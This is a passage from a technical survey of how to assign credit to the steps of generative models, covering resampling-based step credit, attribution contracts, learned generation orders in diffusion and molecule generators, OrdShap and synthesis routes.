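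Crabbé and van der Schaar tested the method on explanations that report which human-recognizable concepts a network detects in heart recordings and pictures of clothing. The explanations became more consistent as the average covered more shifts of the input, and fully consistent once it covered all of them. The groups of permutations in their other experiments had far more than $10^{32}$ members, which is too many for a complete average. Averaging over a sample of them would give only approximate consistency.

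They also caution that averaging makes sense only if the model respects the symmetry. If a SMILES predictor gives `CCO` and `OCC` different solubilities, averaging its explanations would hide the inconsistency. Even a small departure from symmetry can matter. In one experiment, an image classifier's predictions stayed almost the same under rotations and reflections throughout training, but the gradients used by many explanation methods lost the symmetry.

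Shortening an explanation can also bring back an arbitrary choice, a problem that Xu, Tao and Tan (2026) examine in *Automorphism-Induced Non-Canonicity in Top-k Explanations of Graph Neural Networks*. The molecule 1,4-dinitrobenzene has two interchangeable nitro groups, and any method that respects this symmetry must give them equal credit. But many reports show only the bonds with the highest credit, and software often breaks ties by list position. With a limit of ten bonds, the reports for six of 25 such molecules included only one of the two groups.

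Xu's team recommends reporting interchangeable bonds together, which added an average of 0.43 bonds per molecule. Repeating the calculation wouldn't have revealed the problem, because software that always breaks ties the same way gives the same report every time.

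## Order-dependent credit as an explanation of how the model worked

According to the argument from arbitrariness, credit that changes with the order of construction can't explain a property of the finished object. A defender can accept this and still use the credit to explain which decisions in a particular run led the model to the object. Similarly, two chess games can reach the same position through different moves. The position is equally good for White in both games, but explaining how the players reached it in one of them requires following that game's moves.

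This defence requires that the order be the one the model used, that the comparison be with what the model would otherwise have done, and that nobody read the result as a fact about the object. A canonical order fails the first requirement if the model built the molecule in a different order. An average over orders fails it too, because it doesn't describe a single run. FEROM averages over orders because it treats the order as a nuisance, but here the order is part of what needs explaining.

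### Resampling before and after a step

To measure this kind of credit, a researcher lets the model finish many times from the states just before and just after a step, and compares how often it reaches some outcome:

$$c_t = P(\text{outcome} \mid s_t) - P(\text{outcome} \mid s_{t-1}).$$

This is the expected-reward credit from an earlier section, with a reward of 1 if the outcome occurs and 0 otherwise. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that reason in steps, using two outcomes, a correct final answer and the same final answer as in the original run. It calls credit for the second outcome *self-advantage*. For a generated object, self-advantage measures how far a step moved the model towards producing that object, regardless of the object's quality.

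Suppose a model that can write the short function with two assignments and a return statement first decides how many statement slots to open, then writes each statement in one step. Half the time it opens three slots. It then always writes `a = x + 1`, follows it with `b = y * 2` four times out of five and with the mistaken `b = y + 2` otherwise, and always ends with `return a * b`. The other half, it opens one slot and tries to write the whole calculation in a single return statement, which is correct nine times out of ten.

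In this run, the model wrote the three-line function correctly:

| Step | Chance of ending in this text | Credit | Chance of passing the tests | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.40 | – | 0.85 | – |
| Open three slots | 0.80 | +0.40 | 0.80 | −0.05 |
| Write `a = x + 1` | 0.80 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Write `b = y * 2` | 1.00 | +0.20 | 1.00 | +0.20 |
| Write `return a * b` | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

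Opening the slots receives two thirds of the credit for reaching this text, although that step wrote none of the text. The credit belongs to the choice between two ways of writing the function, so no line of the function could receive it. The same choice slightly lowered the chance of passing the tests, so any statement about credit has to specify the outcome.

The first assignment and the return statement get nothing, although the function fails without either of them. By the time the model wrote them, it was certain to do so. If $q$ is the probability that the model takes step $a$ from state $s$, the credit of the step is

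$$c = (1-q)\left[P(\text{outcome} \mid s+a) - P(\text{outcome} \mid s+\text{other})\right],$$

where "other" stands for the average over the steps the model might have taken instead. The bracket contains the difference the step makes, and the factor in front is the chance that the model would have done something else. For `b = y * 2`, this gives $0.2 \times (1 - 0) = 0.2$.

If a model makes no random choices, every step therefore gets a credit of 0, as with the builder who always made ABC in the scaffold example. This applies to a masked diffusion model that always picks its most confident position and most probable token. A researcher can force it to take a different step, but this compares the actual step with one the model would never have taken.

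Resampling has an advantage over removing a part of the finished object because the model continues from the kind of state it normally encounters. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) points out that returning to one of the model's own partial solutions and generating the next step again causes no distributional shift. A molecule with an atom cut out, by contrast, may be unlike anything the model has had to continue.

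### Inevitable steps and steps that return

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, change the comparison so that a likely step can still earn credit. They generate 100 completions that keep a sentence and 100 that replace it, and use only the replacements that differ from it in meaning. This largely removes the factor $1-q$. They then measure the change in the whole distribution of final answers, rather than in the probability of one answer.

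Bogdan and colleagues studied 20 solutions to ten difficult mathematics problems, all written by a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered earlier work had more influence on the final answer than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. Calculations ranked highest in a different test, which interrupted the model after each sentence and made it answer at once. The researchers explain the disagreement by noting that a calculation supplies the answer, but an earlier sentence, such as a plan, may already have determined that the model would do that calculation.

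Replacing one sentence can also underestimate its effect, because the same idea may reappear a few sentences later. *Thought Branches* (2025) calls this resilience and measures it by the number of interventions needed to keep the idea from coming back. It also proposes a measure based on solutions in which the idea never appears. Suppose a molecule generator nearly always adds a nitrogen two steps later if it doesn't add it now. Resampling then gives the nitrogen step little credit for the finished molecule. That credit is correct for this one decision, but it is a poor measure of the model's general tendency to include nitrogen.

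### What resampling finds in real runs

Du and colleagues tested small Qwen3 models on 180 mathematics problems, with ten solutions to each. They split each solution at blank lines and generated 50 completions from every step. In one solution, two similar sentences suggested looking for an error. The first did not change the chance of reaching the final answer, but the second, which led the model to find a sign error in the position of a point, raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.

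When the true chance is one half, an estimate from fifty completions has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 10. A solution with hundreds of steps would therefore produce many false alarms. To reduce this noise, Du and colleagues assume that the chance stays constant except for jumps at a few steps, which lets them pool the estimates between jumps. They call a step consequential if there is at least a 95 percent probability that its jump is larger than 10 points.

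Consequential steps were fairly rare and hard to identify reliably from their wording. Language models that tried to identify them from the text did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best score that the noise allowed. A model trained for this task came close to that limit on solutions with wrong answers, but not on those with correct answers. Someone who judges which steps were decisive by reading a run is therefore likely to get some of them wrong.

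In many runs, there is also little credit to divide among the steps. The smallest model was more likely than not to answer correctly from the first step onward in 24 percent of solutions with its extended reasoning mode off, and in 61 percent with it on. Later steps in such runs can still be necessary for writing out the answer, but they change the odds of a correct answer less.

These experiments all use models that generate text from left to right, so the steps differ only in content. In a masked diffusion model or a molecule generator, a step also includes a choice of where to work next. Resampling can separate the credit for the two choices by comparing the chance of the outcome before the model chooses a position, after it chooses one, and after it fills that position. The two successive differences add up to the credit for the whole step.

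### The Attribution Contract

A credit score has no fixed meaning until someone specifies the question it is used to answer. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes stating five things with every score. The table applies them to the short function example.

| Element | What it specifies | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score | The quantity to explain | The chance of ending in this text |
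| Conditioning | What stays fixed | The steps taken so far |
| Output | The result to explain | The finished function |
| Process | How the model generates | Slots first, then one statement at a time |
| Eligible features | What can receive credit | The steps of this run |

Language models need such a list because each token they write becomes an input to the next prediction. In one of Nguyen's examples, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The words "Le chien est" help predict that "noir" comes next, while the English word "black" accounts for its meaning. A method that can credit all the words gives more credit to the French ones, but if it holds the French words fixed and can credit only the prompt, it gives more credit to "black".

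Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using integrated gradients on a model that wrote answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token was eligible, the model's own earlier tokens received 29 percent of the attribution, the question 25 percent, the system prompt 10 percent, and formatting tokens the remaining 36 percent. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for treating credit for generated tokens as an answer to a question about the prompt. An example would be concluding from these figures that the question mattered less than the model's own words.

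Removing the generated tokens from the list of eligible features also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The rankings before and after the removal had a correlation of 0.63 and shared, on average, little more than half of their top five tokens. Rankings that came from explaining a token's log-probability had a correlation of only 0.57 with those that came from explaining its logit, the raw number from which the model calculates the probability.

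For masked diffusion models, Nguyen defines *denoising-stage attribution*, which assigns credit to the stages of generation. If a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", the aim is to find which stage committed it to Paris instead of another capital. One disturbs a stage, runs the rest of the process, and measures how much the log-probability of the original output falls. Denoising-stage attribution is close to step credit, but Nguyen's experiments don't test it. The result would depend on how one disturbs the stage, and only a disturbance drawn from the model's own alternatives meets the condition about what the model would otherwise have done.

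The conditioning element also covers the reveal order. After changing a token, a researcher can make the model follow the original order or let it choose the remaining positions again. Keeping the order fixed measures what the token contributed through later predictions. Letting the model choose again also captures the token's effect on which positions the model revealed next, which belongs in an account of the run.

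Nguyen found that a similar choice matters in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. Integrated gradients should account for the whole difference between the model's output and its baseline output. With 200 calculation steps, they left a median of 47 percent of that difference unexplained if the model could select sub-networks again at each step, and 17 percent if it kept the original selection.

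### Order as a cause of the result

The order matters in real models because they learn some predictions much better than others, and the order determines how often they have to make the ones they learned poorly. In a masked diffusion model with exact probabilities, the order would make almost no difference, as an earlier section explained, and the defence would be weak.

The effect can be large in Sudoku. In *Train for the Worst, Plan for the Best*, Kim, Shah and colleagues (2025) trained a masked diffusion model with six million parameters and changed only the rule for choosing which cell to fill next. They compared it with autoregressive models of 42 million parameters. The harder puzzles require solving methods that the training puzzles didn't.

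| Model and order | Puzzles solved (%) | Harder puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Masked diffusion, random order | 6.88 | 3.62 |
| Masked diffusion, highest probability first | 18.51 | 9.44 |
| Masked diffusion, largest lead first | 89.49 | 49.88 |
| Autoregressive, not taught a solving order | 9.73 | – |
| Autoregressive, taught a solving order | 87.18 | 32.57 |

The "largest lead" rule picks the cell where the most probable digit is furthest ahead of the second most probable. A cell with probabilities of 0.48 for a 5 and 0.47 for a 7 has a fairly high top probability, but the two digits are almost equally likely. Its lead is only 0.01, so the rule leaves it for later.

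The two kinds of explanation are also unusually easy to tell apart in Sudoku. A proper puzzle has only one solution, so its clues determine every cell. A model with exact probabilities would be certain to solve the puzzle from the start, and no step would earn credit in any order. All the credit in a real run therefore comes from the model's weaknesses. If the model guesses a difficult cell too early and gets it wrong, that step gets negative credit, although the cell is no more important to the solution than any other.

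*Scheduling Thoughts* trained a small network to choose which puzzle cell a one-billion-parameter model fills next. The model solved more puzzles with this learned order than with a random order, several confidence rules, or an order based on human solving methods.

In ordinary text, a model that is free to choose its own order still stays close to left-to-right. *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* let LLaDA-2.1-mini choose which positions to fill in a block of 32 tokens. Excluding end-of-text markers, the reveal order had a rank correlation with left-to-right order of 0.89 when the model filled the most probable token first, and 0.81 under the largest-lead rule. The positions next to existing text are usually the easiest to predict. With a random order, the model scored 69 percent on primary-school arithmetic, compared with 90 to 92 percent for the other three orders. On MMLU-Pro,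 a harder test of knowledge and reasoning, it scored 20 percent instead of 52 to 55.

The end markers are an exception. In one example, the model wrote three tokens from left to right, then placed an end marker in the last position of the block with a confidence of only 0.50. More end markers quickly filled the positions before it, and the model didn't return to the middle of its answer until step 22. It had fixed the length of the answer before writing most of it, much as the model in the function example fixed the number of statements. Resampling from before and after the first end marker would show how much placing that marker affected the answer.

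The best order also depends on the task. In the CORD experiments, starting with correct opening lines helped LLaDA with word problems. For short Python programs, Zhou and colleagues instead revealed correct structural words, such as `if`, `for` and `return`, before the model began. The model scored up to 14.4 percentage points higher than when they revealed the same number of correct tokens at random positions.

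### Orders that models learn

Some models learn their order during training. In LO-ARM, the learned-order molecule generator from the first section, one part of the network chooses which atom or bond entry to fill next, and another part predicts its value. The choice depends on what is already in place. Wang and colleagues compared it with two versions that don't learn an order, using the drug-like molecules of ZINC250k:

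| Order | Valid molecules (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 32.9 |
| All bonds before all atoms, otherwise random | 34.2 |
| Learned | 96.3 |

The learned order was also consistent. Wang and colleagues generated 30,000 molecules with three models trained from different random seeds, and 99.9 percent of the molecules got their bonds before their atoms. The models typically drew the skeleton of bonds, then filled in the entries that record the absence of a bond, and then chose the elements. The second row of the table shows that this broad pattern alone explains little of the improvement, most of which came from adapting the order within each group to the molecule.

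An explanation in which oxygen joins ethane to make ethanol would therefore misdescribe this model, which would usually place both bonds before assigning oxygen to one of the three atoms. In one published example, the last atom to be assigned an element had nearly equal chances of becoming carbon, nitrogen or sulfur. That step would get substantial credit for the resulting molecule, but a chemist's atom-by-atom account has no corresponding step.

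*OrderGPT* learns a single order for all objects of one type. It first trains on random orders and records which parts the network attends to when predicting each other part. It then arranges the parts on a line so that strongly linked ones are close together, and gradually switches training to that order. On English text, the learned order had a Kendall's tau of 0.997 with left-to-right order, although training never specified that order. For human poses, it generated the face first, then the body and feet, and then the hands, whereas the dataset lists the body and feet first.

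The order mattered because the model trained with it. On LAMBADA, a test of text prediction, OrderGPT had a perplexity of 51.0 (lower is better). A comparable model trained on random orders scored 69.3 when tested in random orders and 70.3 when tested left-to-right. Calculating credit for the second model in left-to-right order would therefore rely on an order that looks natural but gives this model no advantage.

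All these results support treating the order as part of how a model works, but they don't show that early steps determine the important parts of the object. Confidence rules and learned orders tend to put easy predictions first, such as the absence of a bond between two distant atoms, and a step that was almost certain to happen gets almost no credit when credit is measured by resampling.

### Separating a part's value from its position

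A model's output can depend on both what a part is and where it comes in a sequence. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates these effects for models that read sequences. It calculates each part's ordinary Shapley value in every possible arrangement of the parts, then averages the values from arrangements that put the part in the same position. This gives the part one average for each position. The mean of these averages is its *value importance*, and the slope of the line that best fits them against position is its *position importance*.

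In the main example, someone draws items from a pile and throws away anything drawn before getting a bag. A hat drawn after a bag is worth 3, a bag is worth nothing by itself, and gloves have value only as a pair of left and right. The sequence is three hats, then a bag, then two right gloves, so its total value is 0. The ordinary Shapley value gives every item 0, because no subset of the items is worth anything in this order.

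Rearranging the items shows that the hats and the bag are valuable, but the original order puts the hats before the bag. Whenever a hat comes after the bag, the two split the resulting value of 3 equally. On average, a hat gets 0 in the first position and 0.3 more with each later position, reaching 1.5 in the sixth. The bag gets 4.5 in the first position and 0.9 less with each later one. Averaged over all positions, each hat gets 0.75, the bag 2.25 and the gloves 0.

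Position importance detects a different kind of order dependence from the one in the scaffold example. There, the score of each set of parts did not depend on their order, so OrdShap would give B the same Shapley value in every position and a position importance of 0. A predictor that gives `CCO` and `OCC` different solubilities could produce a nonzero position importance. The method can therefore help show whether a model uses the order at all, which interactions between parts can't show.

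Order-dependent credit is less suitable for explaining one run of a generator. Most of the rearranged sequences are ones the generator would never produce, so they don't meet the condition of showing what it would otherwise have done. Hill and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts long hospital stays from a patient's tests and medications. Moving a test to a different time often changed the prediction, but some of the resulting histories may be medically implausible. A straight line through the credits by position can miss a part that matters only in the middle of a sequence, so the full table is more informative in that case.

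### When the order is a synthesis route

SynFlowNet is a GFlowNet that builds molecules from purchasable starting materials by documented chemical reactions. Each run produces a molecule and a *synthesis route*, a sequence of reactions that a chemist could try in a laboratory. The order of the reactions therefore has a physical meaning, unlike the order of atoms in a SMILES string.

In a laboratory, changing the order of reactions can change the product. To put a nitro group and a chlorine two positions apart on a benzene ring, a chemist normally adds the nitro group first, because it directs the chlorine to that position. Adding the chlorine first would mostly produce molecules with the groups in other positions. Each state along a route is also a real compound whose solubility a chemist can measure, so the problem of partial objects having no value of their own does not arise.

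Credit that depends on the route is suitable for explaining properties of a chemical synthesis, such as its yield, its cost and its need for a particular intermediate. It doesn't explain the properties of the finished molecule, which are the same by any route.

A physically meaningful route doesn't show why the model chose it. When the reaction rules allow only one next step, resampling gives that step no credit, however important the reaction is in the laboratory. If several reactions are possible, resampling can show how much the model's choice raised the chance of producing the final molecule or of getting a high reward.

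The interpretability study of SynFlowNet by A S and colleagues did not measure this, because its atom scores cover only the decision to stop, not the choice of reactions. The team edited highly ranked parts of two molecules, which raised the molecules' drug-likeness scores by 0.015 and 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. They did not compare these edits with edits to randomly chosen parts, so the result is weak evidence that the ranking found the parts that matter.

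The team then tested whether linear models could predict chemical properties from the network's internal representations of 32,054 molecules. They could, but an untrained network with the same architecture did almost as well. For drug-likeness, the trained network's representations explained 0.586 of the variation and the untrained network's explained 0.581. Across all eleven properties, the largest gain from training was 0.036. Both networks receive a description of the molecule as input, so the information was available whether or not the network had learned to use it.

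A S and colleagues conclude that this kind of test can't detect what training achieved, since only the trained model generates synthesizable molecules with high rewards. Resampling is better suited to detecting this because it uses the model's choices, which training did change. But the team can't apply it to this model, because the trained network no longer exists and they have only the stored representations.

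### When the order is a convention

A model trained only on canonical SMILES strings is the opposite case. The order comes from a software rule and has no physical meaning, but the model learns it. Kenneth and colleagues found that such a model was sensitive to unfamiliar orders, which suggests that the convention can become part of how the model works. Credit in canonical order can then meet all three conditions of the defence.

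The credit can still be chemically meaningless. Benzoic acid is a ring of six carbons with an acid group attached, and 4-methylbenzoic acid has an additional methyl group on the opposite side of the ring. RDKit writes them as follows:

```
benzoic acid:           O=C(O)c1ccccc1
4-methylbenzoic acid:   Cc1ccc(C(=O)O)cc1
```

Suppose a model has learned to generate only these two strings, equally often. In a run that produces benzoic acid, the first character, `O`, raises the chance of that molecule from 0.5 to 1, so it gets a credit of 0.5 and every later step gets 0. Yet both molecules contain this oxygen, as part of the same acid group. They differ only in the methyl group, and the first character rules out a methyl group because the software would have started the string with it if there were one.

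This is correct as an account of the run, because the model's choice of first character determined which molecule it would make. But a chemist who read the same number as a fact about benzoic acid would wrongly conclude that the oxygen distinguishes the acid from its methylated relative.

Training on randomized strings would remove most of this credit. If each string can start at any heavy atom with equal probability, an oxygen comes first in 2/9 of the strings for benzoic acid and 2/10 of those for the other molecule. Writing `O` first would raise the chance of benzoic acid from 0.5 to only 10/19, or about 0.53. About 0.47 of the original 0.5 credit therefore came from the convention.
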